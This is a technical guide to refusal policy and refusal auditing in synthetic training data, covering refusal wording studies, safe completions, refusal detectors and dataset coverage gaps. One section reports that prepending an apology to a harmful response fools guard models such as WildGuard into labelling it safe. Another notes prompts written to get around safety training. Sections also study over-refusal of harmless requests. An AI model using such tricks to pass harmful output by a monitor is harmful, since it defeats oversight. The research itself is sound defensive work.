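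A builder can convert a hierarchy of permissions fairly directly into pairs of rows with different system prompts. A description of character can also be used, but it is better suited to a pipeline in which the generator processes the text, drafts a response and then critiques the draft. Anthropic has released its constitution under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, so a builder can paste it into such a pipeline. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The builder of a moderation model would likewise need to change the parts that assume a general assistant.

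The contrast is easy to overstate, since OpenAI's revision also relies on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. A training set could easily have the same fault if, for example, it contained a thousand refusals of bomb-making requests but nothing about fireworks.

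Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, so a builder who picks Claude as a generator because its published policy looks right should still check what the model actually refuses.

### Choosing a kind of response

For each kind of request, the policy must specify how the model should respond as well as whether it should refuse. For example, a user might ask how counterfeiters copy banknotes and which printer settings work best. A flat refusal is "I can't help with that." A refusal with reasons adds that counterfeiting is a crime and that printer settings would help someone commit it. Partial help explains how counterfeiters copy banknotes but openly declines to give the printer settings. A safe alternative offers something else instead, such as advice on spotting a forged note. Answering within limits covers the whole topic, but in too little detail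 to help anyone counterfeit money.

OpenAI has changed how it recommends wording refusals. In the first Model Spec, the ideal response to a request for shoplifting tips was "I can't help with that." In September 2025, OpenAI changed the recommended style to safe completion, which it expected to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. The October 2026 revision removed much of the detailed style guidance, so a builder who wants consistent wording will probably have to specify it.

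In the studies that Li and colleagues review, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. They also disliked unexplained refusals more than replies that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details.

The reason given for a refusal can also cause offence. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules, and 1% claimed that the model was unable to do the task. The researchers argue that an ethical reason blames the user, and they are most concerned about requests involving suicide and self-harm. About 40% of refusals in that group presented the request or its intention as wrong, whereas clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Li and colleagues did not measure how users felt about the refusals, but the conflict with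 clinical guidance is reason enough to write separate wording for self-harm.

The choice of generator also affects how refusals are worded. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with at most 4% for those from early 2026. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. A builder who mixes refusals from these two models without editing them will teach the target model two styles, and nothing in the request will show which one to use.

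### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe completion as a training method with GPT-5 in August 2025. Training on hard refusals makes the model decide from the request whether to comply or decline. For a dual-use request, that means guessing the user's intention from words that do not reveal it. Safe completion moves the judgement to the response. If h(x, y) is the helpfulness of response y to request x, the aim is roughly to

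maximise h(x, y) over the responses y that the safety policy allows.

A plain refusal is nearly always allowed, but it is seldom the most helpful response. For the firework question, a general explanation of ignition could well score higher and still be safe. OpenAI found that the method improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training, especially in dual-use areas. Zhang and colleagues use similar reasoning in their preference method, which picks a useful warning over a curt refusal.

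Other developers' models already produce many similar responses. Of the refusals collected by Li and colleagues, 39% also gave substantive alternative help, and 55% offered to help with something else. Substantive alternatives were rarest for sexual and violent crimes. That seems right, because a request for help finding a victim has no safe version that the user would want.

There are good arguments against using safe completion for every request. The builder has to decide how much detail is too much, which is harder than deciding whether to refuse, and an error releases harmful information rather than just annoying someone. A patient user may also be able to combine several safe answers into an unsafe one. A response that leaves something out without saying so can mislead an honest user into thinking it is complete.

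Such rows are also harder to check. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels 95% of the time on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all, but only 83% of the time on whether a refusal contained a substantive alternative. A builder who relies on a model to check safe completions should expect more errors than with flat refusals and have people read more of the completions.

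For most datasets, a mixture of responses is sensible. Dual-use requests suit limited answers, which should include a note of what was left out. Clearly harmful requests can get a short refusal with a reason.

### Separating the refusal statement from the reason

The reason given in a refusal matters for more than courtesy. *Refuse without Refusal* separated the refusal statement from the rationale and trained models on different combinations of the two. The researchers mixed 256 safety rows from Bianchi and colleagues' data with 1,024 general rows from Alpaca. They used a larger Llama model to rewrite the safety responses in several versions, leaving the requests unchanged. One version of a response about blowing up a house might open with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information on how to cause harm", while another might start directly with the danger to people and property.

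The researchers tuned four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the tuned models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the harmless part of XSTest and OKTest. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. Lower is better in the first two columns of numbers, and higher is better in the last two.

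| Safety responses used in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, harmless | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Statement, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Rationale, then statement | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

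The usual format, an apology followed by an explanation, produced the most over-refusal. Llama failed to comply with 61% of the harmless XSTest requests after training on that format and with 29% after training on rationales alone. All four models over-refused least when their training rationales named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") instead of referring to it vaguely ("this kind of behavior is illegal").

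Safety fell only slightly. The most worrying result for Llama was the rise from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, and Mistral-7B went from 0% to 6%. But when GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, harmful compliance differed by at most 3 percentage points in any of the four models, and neither format was consistently safer. On four sets of prompts that included attempts to trick the model, Llama complied with an average of 20% after training on the rationale alone, 21% after training on both parts and 25% after training on the refusal statement alone. A flat refusal was therefore the least safe format on these prompts, and it also caused a good deal of over-refusal.

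One explanation is that a fixed opening lets the model react to single words. The researchers measured the entropy of the first token, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each possible token's probability. An entropy of zero means the model is certain how to begin. On harmful requests, Llama's average was 0.04 after training on statements with rationales and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. With natural logarithms, 1.11 is about the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. The model trained on apologies was also more certain on look-alike requests, so it had often settled on its opening before the answer could reflect the details of the question.

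Phrases other than the apology can also reduce compliance with harmless requests. When the researchers began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama complied with 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 71% without that prefix. Replacing the standard refusal statement with 15 different wordings raised compliance from 39% to 55%. Repetition therefore accounts for part of the lost compliance, and a builder who wants to keep the statement can easily reduce the loss by varying its wording.

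Length does not explain the advantage of rationales. Rationales cut to one sentence were about as long as the refusal statement, yet they still led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The effect on general ability is less certain. Average scores changed little, but Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of school mathematics problems after training on rationales alone and 76% after training on both rationales and refusal statements, while Gemma-2-9B did better with rationales alone. A builder who adopts the method should rerun these tests.

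The same ranking appeared with up to 2,048 safety rows and in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tuned no models above 80 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. A builder can get a rough preview without any training, because the advantage also appeared when the researchers put two sample safety responses in a pretrained model's prompt.

Leaving out the refusal statement has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Some users may not realise that the model has declined if it says only "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and not "I can't help with that". Putting the statement after the rationale is a useful compromise. It still gives users a clear refusal, and on harmless XSTest requests it kept about 42% to 86% of the improvement from rationale-only training, depending on the model.

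### Uneven refusals across groups and cultures

A policy whose wording treats everyone alike can still produce a model that refuses some people more often. Another experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* shows how this could happen. The researchers trained Llama on rationales but added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a chosen word. They then tested the model on 50 harmless requests containing that word. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the word was "money" and from 88% to 72% when it was "shoot".

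The effect also spread beyond the chosen word. Compliance with harmless "money" requests fell to 42% when the statement was attached to a word other than "money". That is a drop of just nine answers out of 50, but it occurred in all four such versions.

The experiment did not include the names of ethnic or religious groups, but the same association could form around them because instruction tuning does not treat such names differently from other words. If a dataset mentions a minority mostly in requests for insults and rarely in requests about cooking, weddings or history, the model may learn to refuse when that minority comes up. Members of the minority would meet these refusals most often, since they are among the people most likely to ask ordinary questions about it.

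The refusal policy itself can reflect its builder's culture. A builder in one country may class a question about alcohol, blasphemy or contraception as sensitive when most users elsewhere would find it ordinary. Blind refusal also affects people who live under unjust rules more than others, because they have more reason to ask how to get round those rules.

Some extra care is justified wherever stereotypes are likely, because an answer about a group can do harm that an answer about fireworks cannot. If a user asks what people from a certain region are like, a model may state a stereotype as confidently as a fact. The answer may satisfy the user while harming people who are not in the conversation.

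Instead of refusing, the model can describe a group's customs without attributing them to every member, give the source of a statistic, or correct a false assumption in the question. Refusing a request only because it names a group does not prevent stereotypes in other answers, and it denies ordinary help to the people the refusal is supposed to protect.

One practical check is to write each request about a group several times with different names in it. If r̂ is the policy's decision, S the system prompt and I(A) and I(B) the same request about groups A and B, the default should be

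r̂(S, I(A)) = r̂(S, I(B)).

The builder can allow exceptions, since a comparison that is merely rude about one group may evoke a history of persecution when made about another. If the builder writes down the reason for each exception, someone from a different background can challenge it.

### A sample policy

The following policy is for a general assistant that adults use. The last column shows whether a developer's system prompt can change the decision. If it can, the dataset needs the same request under more than one system prompt.

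| Request | Decision | What the response should contain | Can a system prompt change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where should I stab someone to paralyse them?" | Refuse | One sentence on the harm, then a clear no. No guess about the user's mental health | No |
| "What is the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display?" | Answer within limits | General explanation of ignition and safe handling. Says that it leaves out how to build a device | Yes, a service for children can refer the user to an adult |
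| "Write a joke that demeans an ethnic group." | Refuse | A reason that names the contempt in such jokes, a clear no, and a harmless joke | No |
| "Is this comment prejudiced?", with an insulting comment attached | Answer | A label and a short reason, quoting only the words needed | Yes, a moderation tool can ask for the label alone |
| "How can I dry washing on my balcony if my landlord bans it?" | Answer | Practical options, a suggestion to check the lease, and the risk of a penalty | Yes, a landlord's own help service can limit the answer to its rules |

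## Finding and counting refusals in a generated dataset

Once the builder has a policy, they can check the generator's output against it. An audit starts with a log of the calls that a provider's filter blocked. The builder then searches the remaining text for stock refusal phrases, runs a classifier or a language model over the rows, checks a sample by hand and tabulates the results. The faster steps come first because they find the obvious refusals and leave less work for the slower ones.

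### Logging blocked calls

A blocked call often leaves no text to search, so the builder has to record it when it happens. The log should contain the request, the error code or stop reason, and the field that the generator was supposed to fill.

Filters can block ordinary requests. For *An LLM's Apology* (2025), researchers asked models to write excuses for cancelling plans, and had to drop four requests when testing OpenAI's o1-mini because of content filtering. The filter flagged excuses for missing a couple's massage and for not tidying a cluttered room as sexual content. A builder who counted these as the model's own refusals might switch to another model behind the same filter and lose the same rows again.

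### Matching phrases

A phrase search converts each response to lower case and looks for strings such as "sorry". *SLDR* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, counts a response as a refusal if it contains "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" or "it's important to" anywhere. This rule counts "You cannot freeze this sauce" and a condolence letter that begins "I'm sorry for your loss" as refusals, but misses a polite deflection such as "Let's talk about something else".

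*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compares two detectors on 200 responses, of which 94 were refusals. Its phrase list flagged 57 responses, of which 53 were refusals (93.0% precision). It missed the other 41 refusals, so it found only 56.4% of them (its recall). A language model trained to judge refusals flagged 100 responses, of which 87 were refusals (87.0% precision), and missed only 7 (92.6% recall). The model's total was close to the true 94 partly because its 13 false alarms offset its misses.

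A phrase list works better if the builder makes it from the generator's own output. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) collected each model's most frequent responses and confirmed by hand which ones were refusals. Searching for that wording classified about 72% of all responses as full refusals. A language model then sorted the rest into compliance, partial refusal and refusal, and was more accurate when asked to reason first.

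### Quality filters that deleted refusals

Some early pipelines discarded rows by phrase search. For *WizardLM* (2023), ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into harder or entirely new ones over four rounds. The pipeline rejected a rewritten instruction if the response contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, because a short apology often meant the model was struggling with the task.

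Discarding short, apologetic responses as failed rewrites makes sense when the instruction refers to a missing table. But the filter would also discard "I'm sorry, but I can't help you break into a house," which is a good safety example. It would also skew the style of the remaining refusals, since a 120-word lecture could pass, as could a curt "I can't help with that" without an apology.

*Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), which builds on the same method, lists more specific signs of failure. For example, a response containing "please provide" suggests that the instruction has lost necessary information. Such rules target replies that say the model cannot do the task, and should delete fewer safety refusals.

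Von Recum and colleagues point out that some public datasets deliberately filter out refusals to produce models that do not refuse. A low count in a public dataset may therefore reflect filtering rather than the generator's willingness to comply. Builders of a new dataset can avoid losing refusals by accident if they label "low quality" and "refusal" separately and delete nothing until someone has compared the refusals with the policy.

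### Classifiers and models as judges

A guard model that labels only harm detects refusals poorly. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. An answer and a refusal would both be harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them. They built WildGuard to label harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals separately.

To get training data, the researchers gave several models harmful and harmless requests with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. An early version of the classifier had mislabelled some less clear-cut responses, mostly compliant answers with caveats or warnings, so GPT-4 wrote more examples of those. GPT-4 also labelled the open models' responses, and the researchers moved or removed any that did not match their intended label. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of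 human annotators on 95% of labels for refusals, 92% for harmful requests and 82% for harmful responses. The researchers then tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the finished set of about 87,000 examples.

The table shows how well four detectors found refusals in two sets of human-labeled responses. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 100.

| Detector | F1 on WildGuard's test set | F1 on responses to XSTest |
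|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| LibrAI-LongFormer-ref, an earlier refusal classifier | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| WildGuard | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 92.4 | 98.1 |

The earlier classifier was barely better than the phrase list. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on generic data may miss refusals specific to one application, such as a career adviser's "Let's get back to your CV."

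*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison with new responses to XSTest's 450 prompts. Where all three annotators agreed, WildGuard matched them on 96.3% of responses and phrase matching on 90.0%. Over the full set, WildGuard matched the majority on 89.5%. The disputed responses asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation before giving partial help.

A general language model can act as the judge if its prompt explains the task. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models asked to edit opinionated posts sometimes refused. The judge's prompt explained that a post could moralise without being a refusal. The researchers ran the judge twice and counted an output as a refusal if either run labelled it one, which finds more refusals but also produces more false positives. They found that this worked better than phrase matching.

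Judge models often mistake hedged answers for refusals. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and used a small Gemma model to detect refusals. Three people checked 500 responses that it had labelled as refusals and found a real answer in 27.2% of them. In a typical mislabelled response, the model said it had no survey data and then estimated a score of 3.

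Most of the distortion came from one or two models with long-winded answers. FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model, seemed to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones before correction, and 1.9 points more often after it. Most of the other models' results changed little. A judge's error rate on one generator therefore doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another.

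The judge may also refuse to label responses. Von Recum and colleagues could not evaluate OpenAI's o1 as a classifier because it frequently refused to classify refusals. The audit script should count such replies as missing labels, not as "no".

### Guard models that treat an apology as proof of safety

Builders also use guard models to check that a dataset's refusals contain nothing harmful, but the wording of a refusal can mislead these models. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuard's training data in *When Refusal Looks Safe* and found 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". A guard model trained on this data can learn to treat a response with an apology as safe, whatever follows the apology.

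To test this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. When the sentence came at the start, at least one of three wordings changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful for 38% of the 282 responses. Three control sentences that refused nothing did so for less than 1%. The added refusal wording also changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal for 52% of the responses. A response that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions could therefore enter the dataset as a safe refusal.

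Guard models from other developers had the same weakness to varying degrees, and smaller models were generally worse. Two models trained on data from Aegis2 were much less affected, with rates of about 5%, close to their rates for the control sentences. Safe responses in Aegis2 include explanations and offers of other help as well as direct refusals, so an apology is a less reliable clue to the label. Feng and colleagues also reduced WildGuard's rate from 38% to 3% by disabling some of its internal components. A builder without such a repair can remove the refusal sentence from each supposed refusal and run the guard model on the rest.

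### Checking a sample by hand

People need written rules for what counts as a refusal before they start checking, because the definition can change the count more than the choice of detector does. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labelled 1,706 ChatGPT responses and found a continuum between compliance and refusal. ChatGPT rejected 346 requests (20%) outright. Reuter and Schulze also counted as refusals 215 responses that answered a related but more acceptable question and 85 that disputed a premise, disowned their own answer or lectured the user, which brought the refusal rate to 38%.

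The annotators for Zahraei and colleagues would probably have counted a disowned answer as an answer. Either rule can work if the builder applies it consistently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classifies several such cases. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "I must clarify" but nothing of substance, or if it responds to a harmful request by staying on topic but omitting the usable details. It counts a reply that asks for text the user forgot to include as ambiguous. A builder who wants safe completions would need a separate label for responses that leave out dangerous details, since those may be what the policy requires.

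The sample should also include rows that the detector did not flag. Zahraei and colleagues' 500 responses were all supposed refusals, so checking them could reveal false alarms but not missed refusals.

### Correcting the count

The hand-checked sample gives the detector's recall, r, and its false-positive rate, f, which is the share of non-refusals that it flags. If θ is the true share of refusals, the share of rows flagged is

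p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

The first term is the refusals that the detector finds and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and is named after Rogan and Gladen. If a detector flags 6% of rows and has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the true rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%.

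The corrected total is close to the original, but the detector misclassified many rows, and the correction cannot identify which ones. In a dataset of 100,000 rows, the detector would flag about 4,100 refusals and 1,900 other rows, and miss about 1,000 refusals. A builder who deleted every flagged row would lose those 1,900 good rows, nearly a third of the rows deleted.

The corrected refusal rate also depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the detector flagged four of 200 non-refusals that people had checked, the estimated false-positive rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.8% and 5%. The corrected refusal rate could then be from about 1% to 7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows how much worse this gets with rare events. If only 0.1% of items are positive, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes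 about half of the detections false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak, because r − f is then close to zero.

Recall is harder to measure because missed refusals are scarce. In the example, a random sample of 200 unflagged rows would contain only about two. The builder can check more rows from sensitive topics, where refusals are more common, and then weight the results to match the whole dataset. Recall and the flagged rate must also use the same unit, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) cautions. If a row contains several turns, the builder cannot use recall per turn to correct a flagged rate per row.

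### Tabulating refusals by reason

Builders cannot tell what to fix from the total number of refusals alone. Von Recum and colleagues developed a taxonomy with 16 labels, 14 of which are reasons for refusing. Of the other two, one marks responses that are not refusals and the other marks permitted work on text the user supplied, such as translation.

| Group | Reason | Example of a request the model declines |
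|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | The full text of a book, when the system prompt forbids it |
| Should not | Legal compliance | Tips for shoplifting |
| Should not | Information hazards | How to create a dangerous virus |
| Should not | Intellectual property | The lyrics of a song |
| Should not | Privacy | A mayor's personal phone number |
| Should not | Not safe for work | Explicit, racist or violent content |
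| Cannot | Modalities | A drawing of a cat |
| Cannot | Skill level | A large multiplication |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | The result of a recent match |
| Cannot | Unknown information | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes |
| Cannot | Training data limits | A laptop's exact model number |
| Cannot | Missing context | The nearest restaurant, with no location given |
| Cannot | Missing identity | The model's favourite colour |
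| Cannot | Invalid premise | The date of the unicorn invasion |

The researchers left out "ethical considerations" as a reason because many refusals mention ethics alongside something more specific.

To find refusals in public data, researchers started with a few they had found by hand and with a language model. They converted every row into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for rows close to the average of the known refusals. A language model checked the best candidates, and the researchers repeated the search with the larger set. This method can find refusals that share no stock phrase, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the results cannot show how common refusals are in each dataset.

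GPT-4o suggested categories for the refusals, and one of eight people checked and corrected each suggestion. This produced 8,650 labelled pairs, of which 72.4% had a single category and 25.5% had two. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. OpenOrca supplied 1,315, Natural Instructions 1,182, ShareGPT 884, Alpaca 120 and Dolly 27.

A few categories accounted for most of the refusals. Requests for racist or sexist content were frequent, and many refusals gave no explicit reason. The collection had no refusals about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a builder who reused it would have to write those.

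Preference datasets need a different check from these conversation and instruction datasets, because the preferred response may be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF to be unsafe. Annotators had marked the safer of two responses, and often both were harmful. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. An audit therefore has to cover both responses in each pair.

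Category counts are much less reliable than refusal counts. When four people independently labelled 501 varied refusals, they agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. The best general model in the 2024 comparison, Mistral Large, matched the majority label 52.1% of the time. A small classifier that used embeddings matched it 52.5% of the time and cost about half a cent per 1,000 refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. A builder loses little by merging categories that need the same repair, such as the four kinds of missing information.

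Von Recum and colleagues dropped the chain-of-command category before they trained their classifiers. They found few examples because most public instruction datasets had no system prompts. They decided against generating artificial examples because a system prompt can forbid anything, which leaves the category without clear limits. A classifier trained on the remaining categories therefore has no label for a career adviser that declines a football question. A builder whose rows have system prompts needs to add that label and show the judge the system prompt as well as the request and response.

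The final table should also show which field contains the refusal. In the response field, the builder can compare each refusal with the policy and count wanted and unwanted ones separately. In the request or system prompt field, a refusal by the generator is always a fault, but a phrase search is especially unreliable there. A search for "cannot" would match both "You cannot discuss competitors' products", which is a normal system prompt rule, and "I cannot write this system prompt", which leaves the row without a usable prompt.

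## How a generator's refusals leave gaps in the data

An audit can only count refusals in rows that exist. If the generator declined to write a request, or a script discarded a row it could not parse, the dataset has no row to count. To find these losses, the builder has to compare the dataset with a list of the rows they wanted.

### Defining the coverage gap

Let W be the set of requests for which the builder wants a row, and A the set for which the pipeline yielded a row that passed the builder's checks. The coverage gap is everything in W that is not in A:

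G = W \ A.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, apply the same idea to a model that should refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. They call the set of political requests it should refuse H. Their pipeline, f, has the model write a refusal for each of these requests, and a guard model then checks the result. If f⁻¹(Ref) is the set of requests that end up with a verified refusal, the gap is

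D = H \ f⁻¹(Ref).

After one attempt per request, D held 19.88% of the requests, possibly the hardest ones. Permitted requests can have a gap as well. If Ω is the set of all political requests and f⁻¹(Com) the set with a verified helpful answer, that gap is

(Ω \ H) \ f⁻¹(Com).

A generator can therefore fail by complying when the builder needs a refusal as training data, for example to teach a model to refuse requests for propaganda. It can also fail by refusing to produce text the builder needs, such as propaganda for training a detector.

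The definition works only if the builder fixes W before generating anything. When the generator also writes the requests, a refusal leaves no request to list, so W has to be a plan with numbered slots, such as 50 requests about each of 40 groups in each of five languages (10,000 slots). Without such a plan, the builder could miss that the dataset contains nothing about one group, such as Sikhs.

How large the gap appears also depends on the checks applied to the generated rows. A guard model that rejects sound rows makes the gap look larger than the refusals alone would. Some of the gap goes unnoticed if the guard model accepts the generator's apologies as finished system prompts.

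### Refusals while writing requests

A dataset for training a hate-speech filter needs hateful text in the request field and a label in the response field. In *PersonaHate* (2026), researchers asked three models directly for such text, sending each model 3,400 requests that covered 34 identity groups. A phrase search classed 96.2% of GPT-4o-mini's responses as refusals, along with every response from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. A dataset built this way would have contained about 130 texts, all from GPT-4o-mini, and those could easily lean towards the groups and expressions that its safety training lets through.

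Other models refuse far less. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, sent 1,836 prompts about identity groups to each of nine models. Half the prompts asked for negative text and half for positive or neutral text. Two thirds of the prompts also included wording meant to get around safety training, so the counts below don't show how often the models refuse plain requests.

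| Model | Refused | Hateful texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1,521 | 0 | 315 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,520 | 0 | 316 |
| GPT-4 | 1,137 | 0 | 699 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,043 | 455 | 338 |
| Vicuna | 201 | 874 | 761 |
| Baichuan2 | 111 | 873 | 852 |
| OPT | 24 | 742 | 1,070 |
| Dolly2 | 8 | 857 | 971 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 1,253 | 577 |

The researchers excluded all 5,571 refusals, a third of the 16,524 rows. All the remaining hateful texts came from six of the nine models, and Mistral-7B wrote a quarter of them. A filter trained on such a set would mostly learn to recognize hate speech written by small, older models. GPT-5-nano's refusals also kept harmless material out of the dataset. Only 918 of its prompts asked for negative text, so at least 603 of its 1,521 refusals were of prompts for positive or neutral text.

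The yield can also change between runs. In the original HateBench dataset, GPT-3.5 had produced 1,079 hateful texts and 355 refusals. People labelled that version and a language model labelled the new one, but the difference in yield is too large for the labelling to explain much of it. A builder who reruns an old script can't assume that it will fill the same parts of the dataset.

Losses can differ just as sharply between topics within one pipeline. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a classifier that labels Polish text as hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. The prompts in their main benchmark were commands but most of their training texts were statements, so they used an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure service to write short harmful commands in Polish. They got 340 commands about crime and mention no refusals for that topic. For sexual content,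 they kept 272 and filtered out 12 refusals. For self-harm, Azure's content filter blocked about 90% of the calls, and only 14 of 200 passed.

Górski and colleagues respected the block and used templates instead, combining verbs, targets, actions and contexts into 200 grammatical commands. Templates can only recombine phrases that somebody thought of, so they probably miss many of the ways people write about self-harm. Self-harm, the topic on which the generator helped least, had the fewest examples in the finished training set, about 1,246. It also had the largest synthetic share, at 41%, compared with 7% for crime and 11% for sexual content.

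### A refused system prompt and a refused response

A generator's reply of "I can't help with that" can be usable in one row of a dataset and make another row unusable. It is a usable training target when it responds to the request for a demeaning joke, even if the builder would prefer a refusal that gives a reason.

If the same sentence replaces the greeting-card assistant's system prompt, the row no longer gives the assistant a role or rules. The response field may already contain a good refusal, but the target model can't learn from the row how an assistant with that job should decline.

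When a generator writes an apology in the system prompt field and a good refusal in the response field, a script that drops the row as incomplete loses the good refusal too. If the script keeps the row, the target model won't learn to write the apology, because the loss covers only the response, but it will learn to respond after a system prompt that no developer would write.

If the system prompt field is left empty mainly for harmful requests, missing system prompts will tend to appear with refusals in the finished dataset, and specific ones with helpful answers. The target model could learn that pattern and refuse less readily whenever a developer gives it a system prompt. This is one reason to fill the field, even if only with a default.

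Researchers don't seem to have published counts of refused system prompts. Most public instruction datasets lack system prompts, so few dataset builders have had reason to count them.

A cautious generator is useful when the builder wants refusals in the response field. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes RefusEU, a preference dataset with more than 4,000 pairs in each language. Its builders chose Llama-3.1-70B to write the preferred responses because it strongly tends to avoid harmful content, both in English and in other languages. They also instructed it to refuse. All 1,200 of the preferred responses they audited were safe and valid refusals. Each pair also needed an unsafe rejected response, and the same caution would have been a handicap in writing those.

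### Refusals of harmless work on harmful text

Some harmless tasks start from harmful text. The best-documented example is detoxification, which rewrites an abusive message in neutral language while keeping its meaning. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 11,905 hateful social media posts to rewrite for a dataset called ParaDeHate. The model failed on 4,103 of them, or 34%. A second prompt produced rewrites for 474 of those, and the finished dataset has 8,276 pairs. By subtraction, 3,629 posts are missing because GPT-4o-mini never rewrote them.

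The researchers had picked GPT-4o-mini after a trial on 20 toxic texts, in which it rewrote 16 (80%) and the larger GPT-4o rewrote 14 (70%). The trial used general toxic language, so it showed little about how the model would respond to hate speech.

In an earlier stage of the project, the researchers removed texts that still triggered refusals, as possibly meaningless or beyond repair. People who do this work also give up on some texts. But a refusal doesn't show whether a post has no meaning to preserve or is just very offensive, so a builder would have to read a sample of the removed texts to know which kind the dataset had lost.

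Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, used nine open models to detoxify German, Spanish, French and Russian texts. They removed refusals with a classifier trained for the purpose, then ranked the remaining candidates by

score = (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) × (similarity to the original).

A polite refusal scores well on the first factor but badly on the second, because it shares little with the message it declines to rewrite. A model that copies the insult has the opposite problem. A refusal with values of 0.98 and 0.10 would score 0.098, while a decent rewrite with 0.90 and 0.75 would score 0.675.

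The project's counts of winning rewrites add up to 5,826 for Spanish and 4,310 for French, the same as the number of toxic texts it started with in each language. Every text apparently got a rewrite from at least one of the nine models, although some of the winning rewrites could still be poor. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 1,114 of the French winners and Aya Expanse 32B wrote 142. A model with a low count didn't necessarily refuse often, since its French rewrites may have been weaker.

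Translation is another harmless task that generators decline. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) wanted to translate an English instruction dataset into Hindi. They report that language models often refuse to translate unsafe rows, which made up about 5% of the data and included the examples that teach refusal. The researchers used a guard model to find these rows and sent them to Google Cloud Translation, a conventional service that typically translates such text. Dropping the rows would have left almost no harmful requests in the Hindi half of the dataset.

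### Refusals while labelling

When a generator refuses to label a row, the dataset has no label for that text. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, asked two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They report that the models' guardrails led to substantial "narrative erasure". If the guardrails mainly blocked passages about shootings and retaliation, as seems likely, the remaining themes would leave out much of the violence in the men's lives.

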